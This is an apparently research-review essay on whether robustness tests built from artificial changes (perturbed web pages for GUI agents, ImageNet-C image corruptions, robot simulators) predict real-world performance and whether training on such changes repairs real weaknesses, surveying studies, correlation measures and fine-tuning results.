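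Two of the changes are hard to defend as typical. Web designers rarely tilt buttons and text. If each action has a 35% chance of failing, a seven-action task will finish without a failure only about 5% of the time (0.65^7), and customers would soon abandon a shop that worked like this. Bai and colleagues call the setting moderate. Their software can vary the failure rate, but they published results for only one level. Results at 1%, 5% and 15% would show whether agents struggle at rates that a user might meet.

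The random failures are a fairly clean test of whether an agent notices that a click did nothing. The correct result stays the same, the agent can recover by trying again, and people needed only about three extra steps. The models lost 8 points on average, compared with 28 for the hidden double click. So a test can be fair even at a failure rate that no working website would have. The hidden double click is less clearly fair, even though the page looks completely normal.

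## Whether results on artificial changes carry over to real conditions

Even if a test is fair, an agent that fails on the altered pages may never fail that way on the pages people use. Most of the evidence comes from image recognition and robotics, because researchers in those fields have compared artificial and real conditions far more often than the builders of web tests have.

### Weakness, ranking and failure rate

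Suppose an agent often misses Submit buttons in unusual colours on altered test pages. The weakness carries over if the agent also misses unusually coloured buttons on real sites. A ranking of agents carries over if the agents that do best on the test also do best in real use. The failure rate carries over if an agent that fails on 20% of test pages also fails on about 20% of real ones.

A developer who wants to repair the agent needs to know whether the weakness also appears in real conditions. A company choosing between two agents needs only their ranking to carry over. If the company wants to let the agent pay invoices unsupervised, it needs the failure rate to carry over.

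The invented figures below show how a test can get the ranking right and the failure rate wrong.

| Agent | Failures on altered pages | Failures in real use |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 2% |
| B | 40% | 3% |
| C | 60% | 9% |

The test ranks the agents correctly but exaggerates their failure rates by a factor of 7 to 13. Dividing every test score by ten wouldn't fix this, because the factor differs between agents. The figures also don't show whether any weakness carried over. All the failures on altered pages might come from odd colours and all those in real use from forgotten instructions, and agent A might lead in both because it is a better model in general.

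Researchers usually summarise comparisons of this kind with Pearson's correlation coefficient. If x is each agent's test score and y its real score, with means x̄ and ȳ, then:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The correlation coefficient r is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and about 0 if there is no linear relation. For the invented agents it is 0.92, even though the failure rates are far apart, because r does not depend on how steep or how high the line is. So a high correlation is not evidence that failure rates carry over.

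*DREAM* (2026) compared three robot policies (a policy is the model that turns camera images into movements) on a real robot and in a simulated reconstruction of the same scene. The simulator ranked the policies correctly on both tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. But its success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points lower than on the real robot in every case except one, where the policy did badly in both settings.

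### ImageNet-C and the dispute of 2020

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known set of artificially altered images. A program applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet photos, each at five strengths. They include several kinds of noise and blur, simulated snow, frost and fog, changes in brightness and contrast, and JPEG compression. The photos already have labels, so the test requires no new labeling, and anyone can compare a network's predictions on the same photo with and without fog.

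In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested whether networks that resist such corruptions also cope better with natural changes. They ran 204 networks under 213 test conditions. One natural test was ImageNetV2, a set of new, unmodified photos that other researchers had collected by repeating the procedure used for the original ImageNet test. People do about equally well on the old and new photos, but networks do worse on the new ones.

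A network that is better on ordinary photos also tends to be better on every other set, which makes raw scores misleading. Taori and colleagues give the example of a network that scores 80% on the ordinary photos and 75% on the new ones, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second network wins on the new photos but loses 14 points in the move, against 5 for its rival. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they defined effective robustness:

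ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁(f) is network f's accuracy on the ordinary photos, and acc₂(f) is its accuracy on the new ones. β(acc₁(f)) is the accuracy on the new photos expected of a standard network with the same accuracy on the ordinary ones. β comes from a line fitted, on a transformed scale, to 78 networks with no special training for robustness. For example, a very large Google network lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 where the line predicted a loss of 8.6, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points.

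Effective robustness to the image corruptions barely predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. For adversarial attacks, which are tiny pixel changes computed to fool a network, the correlation was −0.05. Part of the reason may be that some networks had been trained on alterations similar to those in the tests. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) found that networks do well on corruptions that resemble the alterations in their training, and that much of this advantage disappears on a new set of corruptions.

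*The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), by a team that included Hendrycks, disputed the pessimistic conclusion. The team tested networks on real blurry photos and found that every method that had helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photos.

I think both results can be correct. The photos in ImageNetV2 are not especially blurry or foggy, so there was no strong reason to expect resistance to blur and fog to help with them. Taori and colleagues refuted the idea that an average over many corruptions measures robustness in general, but not the narrower idea that artificial blur predicts performance on real blur. They say that particular corruptions may predict particular natural changes. In their data, resistance to adversarial attacks was the best predictor of consistent answers on neighbouring video frames, where the changes are also very small.

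### What later image studies found

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, examined which selections of synthetic corruptions best predict robustness to natural changes in images. They sorted 40 corruptions into six categories, such as blurs, colour distortions and changes in lighting, by checking whether training on one corruption also helped with another. They then assembled thousands of small test sets at random from these corruptions and compared each with five sets of natural images, using 21 networks. Among test sets with six corruptions, those that drew on all six categories predicted robustness on each of the five natural sets better than those that drew on two or three. This is some of the best evidence for valuing diagnostic coverage, although the gains were modest.

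Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) give the most direct recent answer in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They compared the networks' scores under the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, at medium strength, with their scores on real street photos taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The table lists the correlations alongside the earlier ones.

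| Study | Artificial change | Real condition | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues | Average of many corruptions | New ordinary photos (ImageNetV2) | 0.24 |
| Laugros and colleagues | Six corruptions from two categories | ImageNetV2 | 0.69 |
| Laugros and colleagues | Six corruptions from six categories | ImageNetV2 | 0.75 |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Average of 15 corruptions | Night and bad weather | 0.76 |
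| Agnihotri and colleagues | Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy on average, but individual corruptions can be poor proxies. The brightness test, for example, is of little use for predicting how a system will handle driving at night. Artificial frost was a better guide to real fog than artificial fog was, so a corruption's name doesn't tell you which real condition it stands for.

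Agnihotri and colleagues point out that the artificial snow looks different from real snow to a person, yet it had the highest correlation of all. An artificial change needs to make the same networks fail as the real condition does, and human judgements of realism are an unreliable guide to whether it will.

The studies also measured different things. Taori and colleagues corrected for a network's ordinary accuracy, while the other two teams didn't. Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy. They report that their networks had comparable accuracy on ordinary photos, but the networks range from a small ResNet-18 to a very large ResNeXt-101, so general ability may explain some of the correlation. It may also explain some of the 0.76, since a network that labels clear streets well will probably also label snowy ones well. Raw scores are the right ones to compare for a buyer who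 wants the network that works best in the snow, for whatever reason, but they are weak evidence that a particular weakness has carried over.

*CNS-Bench* (2025) found that the ranking of networks can change as a corruption gets stronger, including on ImageNet-C, and that an overall average hides this. A test at one strength may therefore rank networks correctly for light fog but wrongly for thick fog.

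According to *LAION-C* (2025), most ImageNet-C corruptions are now familiar to models trained on huge collections of web images, which already contain many blurry and badly compressed pictures. The paper introduces six new distortions designed to be unlike anything on the web. Their unfamiliarity keeps the test difficult, but also makes it less clear which real condition, if any, the results apply to.

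Another approach is to make the artificial images more realistic. *CrowdCC* (2026), a test for systems that count people in crowds, adjusted its artificial rain and snow until several measures of the images' appearance fell within the range found in real weather photos. *CrowdCC* notes that this checks only appearance, not whether robustness rankings carry over to real conditions.

### A case where the kind of fog decides the winner

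In *Failure or Drift?*, Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026) studied programs that work out a camera's path from its video, as a self-driving car might. They altered one recorded drive in 115 ways and compared how far the paths estimated by two learned systems, DPVO and DROID-SLAM, strayed from the true one.

DPVO was more accurate than DROID-SLAM in 30 of 43 comparisons that used simple filters, such as noise, blur or a change in brightness. DROID-SLAM was more accurate in all 33 comparisons that used changes based on the scene's depth or physical structure, such as fog that thickened with distance. If a tester had used only one kind of change, their choice of system would have depended on which kind they used.

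The next comparison paired real drives in rain, on a winter morning and in the evening each with a combined artificial effect, such as rain plus altered contrast. DROID-SLAM won all three artificial comparisons. It also won on the real winter drive and on the real rainy drive, where its margin was 16.4 metres, compared with 18.0 in the artificial version. On the real evening drive, DPVO won by 10.9 metres. A uniform change in brightness does not reproduce the headlights, uneven light and constant camera exposure adjustments of a real evening drive.

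Two correct rankings out of three is weak evidence that such tests work. With only two systems to rank, a coin toss would get at least two out of three right half the time. Each condition also had only one real drive, on a different route from the artificial ones. The reversal between simple and physical effects rests on far more comparisons and is the more useful finding. For web pages, it suggests that how a tester produces a change could matter as much as what the change is called. For example, zooming out in a browser redraws the text and may rearrange the layout, while shrinking a screenshot does neither.

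### A matched scene against many varied ones

Robotics offers the most direct comparison of photorealism with coverage. Testing a policy on a real robot takes hours of supervised work, which is a strong reason to use a simulator. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) built SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for testing policies trained on real camera images. They tried two ways of handling the visual differences between the simulator and the laboratory.

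Visual Matching makes one simulated scene look as much like the real one as possible. The team put a photo of the real background behind the simulated objects, projected photographed textures onto the objects and corrected the colours of the robot's arm. Variant Aggregation varies features such as the background, lighting and table texture, without trying to match the real scene, and averages a policy's success over all the versions. The idea comes from domain randomization, a method for training robots in simulation.

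To compare the two, Li and colleagues used Pearson's r and a measure of their own, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). Let Rᵢ be policy i's real success rate. If the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order, the violation is the real gap between them, |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|. If the order is right, the violation is zero. With N policies:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ violation(i, j)

The MMRV is the worst ranking mistake involving each policy, averaged over the policies. Suppose three policies really succeed 80%, 75% and 20% of the time. A simulator that swaps the top two makes a mistake of 0.05 for each of them and none for the third, so the MMRV is 0.033. If it swaps the bottom two instead, the MMRV is 0.367. An ordinary rank correlation would be the same for both swaps, although the first could easily be due to luck in the real trials.

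The table gives the results for six policies and three kinds of task. A good simulator has a high r and a low MMRV.

| Task | r, matched | r, varied | MMRV, matched | MMRV, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a Coke can | 0.976 | 0.960 | 0.031 | 0.084 |
| Move one object near another | 0.855 | 0.887 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Open or close a drawer | 0.942 | 0.486 | 0.027 | 0.235 |
| Average | 0.924 | 0.778 | 0.056 | 0.143 |

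Matching did better on average, and Li and colleagues recommend it. But almost all of the difference in r comes from the drawer task. Over the other two tasks, the average r is 0.92 for both methods. The varied scenes also did much better than a common shortcut, which scores a policy by how closely its predicted movements agree with recorded demonstrations. The shortcut's average r was only 0.31.

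In another drawer experiment, partial realism was worse than none. The MMRV was 0.087 with no visual matching. It rose to 0.142 with a real background and a realistic drawer but an unmatched robot arm, and fell to 0.050 only when everything matched. Li and colleagues suspect that inconsistency between the parts of a scene confuses the policies. I wouldn't rely heavily on this result, because the experiment had only three policies and a single swap in the ranking can account for a difference this large.

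The choice of the six policies also makes high correlations easier to achieve. Three of them are the same model at different stages of training. One of these comes from the very beginning, when the model could do little, and almost any simulator would rank it below the finished version.

Variant Aggregation and GUI-Perturbed have different purposes. Li and colleagues wanted to predict success in an ordinary laboratory, so they averaged out the effects of strange-looking scenes. GUI-Perturbed studies those effects. Li and colleagues' comparison supports using realistic scenes to rank models by their ordinary performance, but it doesn't show whether a weakness found in a strange scene is genuine.

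### Weaknesses that appeared on real robots

In another experiment, Li and colleagues changed one feature at a time in both the simulator and the laboratory. New camera positions and table textures greatly reduced success in both settings, while changes in lighting and extra objects had little effect. The effects of new table colours were also similar in size, with plain colours lowering success by 2 points in simulation and 4 in reality, and patterned ones by 24 and 25.

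They also used the simulator to predict how changing the look of a real robot's arm would affect two policies, Octo-Base and RT-1-X. In simulation, Octo-Base never succeeded when the arm had its original, uncorrected colours, but succeeded in 29.3% of attempts with one of the corrected versions. RT-1-X was less sensitive to the change. The team then covered a real robot's arm in gift-wrapping paper, and Octo-Base's performance again fell more than RT-1-X's.

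This is a nearly ideal answer to the off-range objection, because an unrealistic picture revealed a dependence on the arm's appearance that also turned up on a physical robot. It doesn't show that the weakness matters in use, since robots aren't normally covered in gift wrap.

Other teams have found similar but looser agreement. *THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay et al., 2024) applied 14 kinds of change to simulated tasks and repeated similar changes with real objects. The simulated results accounted for about 61% of the variation in the real ones. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) replaced the simulator with an image generator that edited ordinary camera pictures, which is closer to editing a saved web page. Over more than 500 real trials, a score based on the edited pictures identified which changes would hurt a policy most. The method only covers changes visible to a camera, so it would miss a slippery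 object, much as a test based on still screenshots would miss a button that needs two clicks but gives no visible sign of it.

### What newer simulators add

SIMPLER's good results did not hold up in later testing. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared SIMPLER and two other simulators, VLA-Arena and REALM, with real robots, using five more recent policies. It also scored how much each kind of change hurt the policies, from 0 (the least harmful change) to 1 (the most harmful).

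| | Rank correlation with real robots | Harm from appearance | Harm from layout | Harm from wording | Harm from new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robots | | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.58 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | not tested |

A developer who relied on SIMPLER would have spent effort on appearance, which hardly mattered on the real robots. One who relied on VLA-Arena would have underestimated how much trouble the policies had with new objects. REALM gave roughly the right priorities and also ranked the policies most accurately. The study concludes that a simulator should make policies fail the way they fail in reality.

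The study also concludes that simulators should look realistic, but its evidence for this is weaker. The three simulators differ in their physics and in how they alter the scene, as well as in how they look. The averages also hide large differences between kinds of change. VLA-Arena ranked the policies perfectly when the wording of the instructions changed, but no better than chance when the appearance changed. For changes in appearance, SIMPLER had the best rank correlation of the three, at 0.7. With only five real attempts per policy, task and kind of change, part of the real-world ranking is probably luck.

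*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for photorealism. Its method turns a short video of a real room into a simulated copy that is hard to tell from the original. Across six rooms, the correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.9 and was never below 0.81. On Libero, a popular hand-built simulator, nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95%, so the scores did little to separate policies that were good on real robots from those that were poor.

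However, tests in these lifelike copies ranked the policies accurately only after Jain and colleagues had briefly trained each policy on simulated scenes from other rooms. They traced the problem mainly to visual differences that a person would hardly notice, such as missing shadows between objects. After the extra training, cruder, untextured versions of the scenes also gave decent correlations, though the lifelike ones remained the best. So a scene can look right to people and still not work for a model, which is the reverse of what happened with the artificial snow.

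Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *Contact-Anchored Policies*. Their simulator, EgoGym, gives up visual realism for speed and variety, with 915 objects, random textures and distracting items. An evaluator who didn't know the simulated results tested four versions of their policy on a real robot, and the real and simulated scores agreed closely.

Success rates in EgoGym were also close to those on real robots. Cui and colleagues' finished policy picked up objects in 79.9% of simulated attempts, compared with 83.2% on one real robot and 79.0% on another. A rival policy, π0.5, succeeded in 20.9% of attempts in simulation and 25.0% in reality. Cui and colleagues had used EgoGym throughout development, which might have tuned their own policy to it, but that can't explain the match for π0.5. The evidence is still limited, because it covers only two policies and one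 simple skill, and the margins of error on the real figures range from about 8 to 15 points.

*RoboWorld* (2026) went furthest from plausible conditions. Its simulator is a neural network that generates video of what the robot would see next, and GPT-4o scores the results. In scenes starting from ordinary photos, the scores for eight policies correlated at 0.989 with a real-world leaderboard. When the team edited the starting photos to show places such as a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and an underwater station, the correlation with the same leaderboard was still 0.970.

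This result shows that policies tested in absurd surroundings can rank almost the same as they do in ordinary rooms, at least when they differ a lot in ability. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to rank agents with odd-looking pages. The team also takes the result as a sign that RoboWorld could test robots before they go to places like a spacecraft. It isn't really evidence of that, because the leaderboard comes from ordinary rooms and nobody ran the robots in a spacecraft.

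Some teams now combine the two approaches. *X2Real* (2026) randomises its scenes heavily but matches each simulated robot's appearance and movements closely to the real machine. This seems sensible, since in reality the same robot has to work in many different scenes.

However, a correct ranking doesn't make the success rates usable as forecasts. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), a simulator ranked the better of two policies higher in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the policies had success rates of 40% and 35% in reality, but 37.5% and 73.75% in simulation. The ranking error is minor because the two policies were nearly equal in reality, but the simulator overestimated the weaker policy's success rate by almost 39 percentage points.

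### The missing comparison for web agents

A search of the literature found no study that scores the same agents on perturbed web pages and on live sites and reports the correlation. One may exist, but this report has no correlation to cite for web agents like those for SIMPLER or ImageNet-C.

*WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark of tedious tasks on simulated websites, comes closest to testing whether results on artificial changes carry over to real conditions. In a small check, three models were run on both the simulated tasks and 70 similar tasks written for live sites.

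| Success rate | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated sites | 48.3% | 36.8% | 3.4% |
| Live sites | 31.4% | 24.3% | 5.7% |

The order is the same, and Pearson's r for these three pairs is above 0.999, but the simulated sites overstated GPT-5's success rate by 17 points and slightly understated GPT-4o's.

Even the ranking is uncertain, except for GPT-4o's last place. On the live sites, GPT-5 completed 22 tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The live tasks also differed from the simulated ones, so they may have been harder. And the simulated sites were ordinary-looking replicas, so the comparison doesn't show whether results from restyled or shuffled pages carry over to real sites.

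Live sites are an imperfect standard, partly because many block agents. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) notes that a failure on a live site mixes the agent's limitations with the site's restrictions. *TimeWarp* (2026) adds that major redesigns happen over long periods, so measuring their effect on live sites would take years of repeated tests, and the correct answers to the tasks could change in that time.

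Test builders have instead tried to make artificial conditions more like real ones. *WebForge* (2026) generates websites with product details and pictures from real shops, models their layouts on real sites, and adds cookie notices, pop-ups and network delays. These features are good reasons to expect results to carry over better, but this still needs to be measured, since some robot simulators looked lifelike but ranked policies badly.

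A better study could use past redesigns. Researchers could run the same tasks on saved copies of a site from before and after a redesign, and on artificially restyled versions of the old copy. Archives already hold such copies for many sites. Saved pages don't block agents, and their content stays the same. If the same agents' scores drop most on both the restyled pages and the real redesign, that would support the warning from Wang and colleagues that agents with fixed visual habits may break when a site changes. The study would need many more models than the three related ones in GUI-Perturbed, because two rankings of three models agree by chance one time in six.

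## Whether training on artificial changes repairs real weaknesses

A developer can also check whether a weakness is real by trying to train it away, which I'll call the repair test. Suppose an agent misses Submit buttons in unusual colours, and the developer trains it on thousands of recoloured pages until it finds the buttons. If the agent then also makes fewer mistakes on unaltered real pages, the artificial failures probably reflected a real weakness. If only its score on recoloured pages rises, it has just learned to handle recoloured pages.

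A test of whether training on recoloured pages helps a model with real ones needs two precautions. Extra training of any kind might help, so a second copy of the model should get the same amount of training on the same pages in their original colours. The real test pages must also include some where the colour and label disagree. They agree on most forms, so a small sample of ordinary pages could easily fail to show an improvement.

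### Inoculation by fine-tuning

An early version of this idea comes from language research. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) studied models that did well on a standard test but badly on altered copies of it. They fine-tuned each model (continued its training) on a small number of altered examples, then tested it on new standard and altered examples.

| Result of the fine-tuning | What Liu and colleagues infer |
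|---|---|
| The altered score catches up and the original score holds | The original training data lacked variety, but this type of model can cope |
| Neither score changes | The model has a weakness that exposure doesn't fix |
| The original score falls | The altered data conflict with the original data in some way |

All three results occurred. In most of the tests, a model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One alteration added "and true is true" to the end of a sentence, which doesn't change its meaning. After training on 100 such examples, a model called ESIM recovered over 90% of its lost accuracy and did as well as before on normal sentences. Spelling mistakes gave the second result, even for a version of ESIM that also read words letter by letter.

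A set of arithmetic questions produced the third result. After training on 100 examples, ESIM closed the whole gap but got much worse at the original test. The model had probably not learned arithmetic from so few examples. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules were enough to score over 80% on the altered set. For instance, 35% of its items contained "more than" or "less than", and the answer to 95% of those was "neutral".

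The first result is weaker evidence than a successful repair test, because it only requires the original score to hold, not rise. People rarely end a sentence with "and true is true", so a model that learns to ignore the phrase may be no better at reading ordinary text. The result shows a gap in the training data, but not that the gap caused problems outside the test.

Later work also found the third result in a newer model. In *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), fine-tuning the model on 100 to 300 altered examples improved its answers to altered questions about tables but worsened its answers to the original questions.

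### Unrealistic training data that worked

Domain randomization, the robotics method that inspired GUI-Perturbed, trains models in simulators with a randomised appearance. In the best-known demonstration, *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained a neural network to locate an object, such as a cone or a cube, on a table in front of a robot. The training images came from a simulator that gave every surface a random flat colour, gradient or checker pattern. The simulator also varied the lighting, the camera position and the number of other objects on the table.

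The team then tested the network on 480 webcam photos of a real table. It located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, and a robot using its estimates picked up the target in 38 of 40 attempts. With 10,000 training images, accuracy got much worse when the images used fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures.

Another of the team's experiments comes close to testing whether artificial changes repair a real weakness. Networks trained without any extra objects in the scene had an average error of 1.5 cm on real photos of a single object, but 7.2 cm when clutter surrounded it. Adding randomly coloured simulated clutter to the training images cut the error on cluttered photos to 1.8 cm.

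The simulated scenes were partly realistic. Tobin and colleagues placed the simulated camera near the real one's position and varied it by only a few centimetres. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), engineers usually match the simulator to the real system as closely as they can before randomising it, so that the range of variation includes the real system.

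This success justifies unrealistic training data, but not unrealistic test data. It doesn't matter that checkered tables look silly if a network trained on them works on real photos. But if a network fails a test made of checkered tables, we need other evidence to tell whether the failure matters. Wang and colleagues use the method for testing, so the robot's success doesn't by itself support their defence of unrealistic pages.

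### The attempted repair in GUI-Perturbed

Wang and colleagues tried to repair the weaknesses by fine-tuning UI-TARS-1.5, the model with the largest drop on relational instructions, on altered pages made by the same program as the test pages. Some runs used 6,500 examples and others about 25,000. Another run used 25,000 examples from five existing collections of unaltered screens.

All the runs used LoRA, which keeps the model's original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are narrow matrices. Their shared inner dimension, the rank, was 8. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, this means learning 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. In total, the runs trained 0.042% of the model's parameters.

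The table shows the results, averaged over runs with and without written reasoning. The first column of figures covers both types of instruction.

| Training | Hit rate, original pages | Loss from 70% zoom, direct | Loss from 70% zoom, relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 5.6 points | 5.4 points |
| 6,500, all alterations | 63.1% | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| 6,500, restyled pages only | 63.1% | 5.8 | 5.6 |
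| 6,500, zoomed pages and smaller text | 63.1% | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| 25,000, all alterations, one pass | 62.9% | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| 25,000, all alterations, three passes | 61.4% | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| 25,000, unaltered screens | 62.9% | 5.8 | 5.4 |

No training run helped on average. Even a model trained on zoomed pages lost as much performance from zooming as it had before training. Zooming still had a significant effect in 23 of 24 tests of the trained models. Wang and colleagues report 27 of 28, but that includes four tests of the untrained model.

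They also conclude that more data made performance worse. In the run with three passes over 25,000 examples, the hit rate on original pages fell by about two points, and accuracy on one part of ScreenSpot-v2, a standard grounding benchmark, fell by about six. But a single pass over what appears to be the same data did almost no harm, so the repetition may have done more damage than the amount of data.

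The training seems to have taught the models very little. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that the models memorised quirks of the altered pages, but a model that had done so should have improved on pages altered in the same way, and none did on average.

The experiment can't settle whether the weaknesses are real, because the repair test measures what happens on real pages after the artificial failure is gone, and here it never went away. Training on real screens failed too, which suggests that the training method is at fault, although in the scheme of Liu and colleagues the result looks like a weakness in the model that exposure can't fix.

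GTA1, a version of UI-TARS-1.5 trained further with reinforcement learning, is further evidence that the training method was at fault. Its training data came from the same five collections as the unaltered screens in the last row of the table, yet it hit 79.3% of the targets on the original pages, compared with 62.9% for the LoRA run. The two may also have differed in the amount of data, so the method may not explain the whole gap. GTA1 still lost accuracy when pages were zoomed out.

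Wang and colleagues accept that their recipe was a conservative one and don't claim that training can't fix these failures.

### Training on several designs of the same site

*TimeWarp*, released in March 2026 by Farhan Ishmam and Kenneth Marino, had more success with a different kind of alteration. They built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs. Five imitate web design from about 2000 to 2025, and the sixth is minimal and belongs to no period. The content and the 231 tasks stay the same across designs, but the steps needed to complete a task can change. For example, the encyclopedia's oldest design has its search box at the bottom of the page, while the 2024-style news site hides its search box behind an icon.

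To collect training data, a person corrected a written plan for each task on one design, and GPT-5 then followed the plan on all six designs, producing 757 successful runs. Ishmam and Marino trained three small open models to imitate GPT-5's notes, plans and reasoning as well as its actions, then tested them on tasks that were not in the training data.

Average success over the six designs rose from 20.4% to 37.7% for Qwen-3 4B and from 0.7% to 27.0% for Llama-3.1 8B. It fell slightly for the "thinking" version of Qwen-3 4B, from 28.8% to 27.4%. Variety alone wasn't enough, since training on all six designs lowered Qwen-3 4B's score to 18.5% when it imitated only GPT-5's actions.

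The most useful results for the repair test come from models not trained on the minimal design. The table lists their success rates on that design.

| Designs used in training | Qwen-3 4B | Qwen-3 4B Thinking | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 29.5% | 0.8% |
| Oldest only | 12.9% | 13.3% | 11.7% |
| 2020s only | 17.8% | 15.9% | 16.5% |
| All five period designs | 29.7% | 27.9% | 26.2% |

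Training on one design made both Qwen models worse on an unfamiliar one. Qwen-3 4B's performance dropped more when the designs differed more. After training on the oldest design, it completed 23.0% of the tasks on that design but only 9.7% on the 2020s design, down from 18.8% before training. This directly supports the warning that an agent can learn habits that fail when a site is next redesigned, at least for small models trained on one version of a site.

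Training on five designs avoided most of this damage, and Qwen-3 4B gained almost 7 points on the design it hadn't seen. But using five designs also meant about five times as many training runs as using one. A comparison with equal numbers of runs would show how much of the gain comes from variety.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement is robustness rather than general skill. The gap between Qwen-3 4B's scores on its best and worst designs was 4.5 points before training and 5.8 after training on all six. Llama could hardly do the tasks before training, so most of its gain must come from learning to operate a website.

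These results don't contradict those of GUI-Perturbed, because the training was different. Ishmam and Marino updated all the weights in their main experiments. When they tried LoRA at ranks 4, 8 and 16, it did much worse than full training, which is another reason to suspect the rank-8 recipe. Their trained models also read the accessibility tree, not screenshots. The performance of untrained models that used screenshots varied much more between designs, from 2.6% to 21.4% for one model, but Ishmam and Marino didn't try to repair that weakness.

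### Repair tests on live sites

A held-out design is still one that the researchers built, but *Fara-1.5* (2026), which presents a family of computer-use models, includes tests on live websites. Its developers trained a model on synthetic copies of four sites, including Apple and GitHub, and report that it then did better on the live versions. The copies imitated those same sites, so the result supports training on faithful copies but doesn't show whether training on bizarre pages would help.

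Tests on live websites cover only some sites because many block agents. *AutoWebWorld* (2026) describes models trained on 29 generated websites and tested on just the nine most stable live sites in one benchmark.

Whether a training site works may matter more than how it looks. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 500 websites and found that only 48.6% of the tasks on them could be completed, because of faults such as broken links. Automatic checks and repairs raised this to 94.8%. Agents trained on the repaired sites did better on three other benchmarks, though these were also simulations.

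### When models have trained on the test

Training on artificial changes makes a pass on the test harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues have published the program that alters their pages, so any developer can produce thousands of training pages with the same changes. A model trained on them might pass because it no longer relies on colour or position, or because it has become familiar with those particular changes. A failure is still informative, perhaps more so, because it occurred despite that training.

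Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, found that image-recognition networks trained on one kind of distortion beat people at recognising images with that distortion but did very badly with others. Even with two kinds of random speckle, salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise, training on one didn't protect against the other.

Leaving the exact test changes out of the training data isn't enough, as *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, by Eric Mintun and colleagues, shows. Networks trained on overlaid, shifted copies of images got better at recognising blurry ones, because the overlaid copies look a little like blur. To measure this kind of resemblance, the team defined a distance between a set of training alterations A and a test corruption c:

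d(A, c) = minₐ ‖f(a) − f̄(c)‖

Here f(a) describes how training alteration a changes a network's internal representation of an image, and f̄(c) is the average change caused by the corruption. The formula uses the closest alteration in A rather than the average because a few similar training images can be enough for a network to handle a corruption. In one experiment, a network performed well on a type of noise until that noise was almost absent from its training data. By the same logic, a small number of zoomed pages in a huge training set could spoil a zoom test.

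Mintun and colleagues then chose ten new corruptions that were as unlike those in ImageNet-C as possible. They adjusted the strengths so that a network with basic training had about the same error rate on both sets. The table shows how much three special training methods reduced the error rate compared with basic training.

| Training method | Reduction on ImageNet-C | Reduction on the new corruptions |
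|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| AugMix | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian perform equally well on ImageNet-C. Tests on the new corruptions show that most of AugMix's benefit is fairly general, while nearly all of Patch Gaussian's came from its similarity to the corruptions in ImageNet-C. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training images, and ImageNet-C includes several kinds of noise.

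Mintun and colleagues therefore recommend keeping some types of corruption for testing only, as researchers already do with some images. For web agents, this means holding out whole kinds of change as well as pages. We would learn little from testing an agent at 80% zoom after training it at 70%. The 42 types of interference that Wu and colleagues collected would be a good source of held-out changes.

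A held-out change can also be too different. Training on recoloured buttons gives an agent no reason to handle slow pages better, so a failure on slow pages wouldn't show that the training had failed. The best held-out change would probably test the same suspected weakness in another form. For an agent trained on recoloured buttons, a tester could turn the whole page grey, or put a bright green banner beside a plain Submit link. An agent that has stopped relying on colour should cope with both. Such changes stay useful only while developers don't train on them, so test builders would have to keep some private or replace them regularly.
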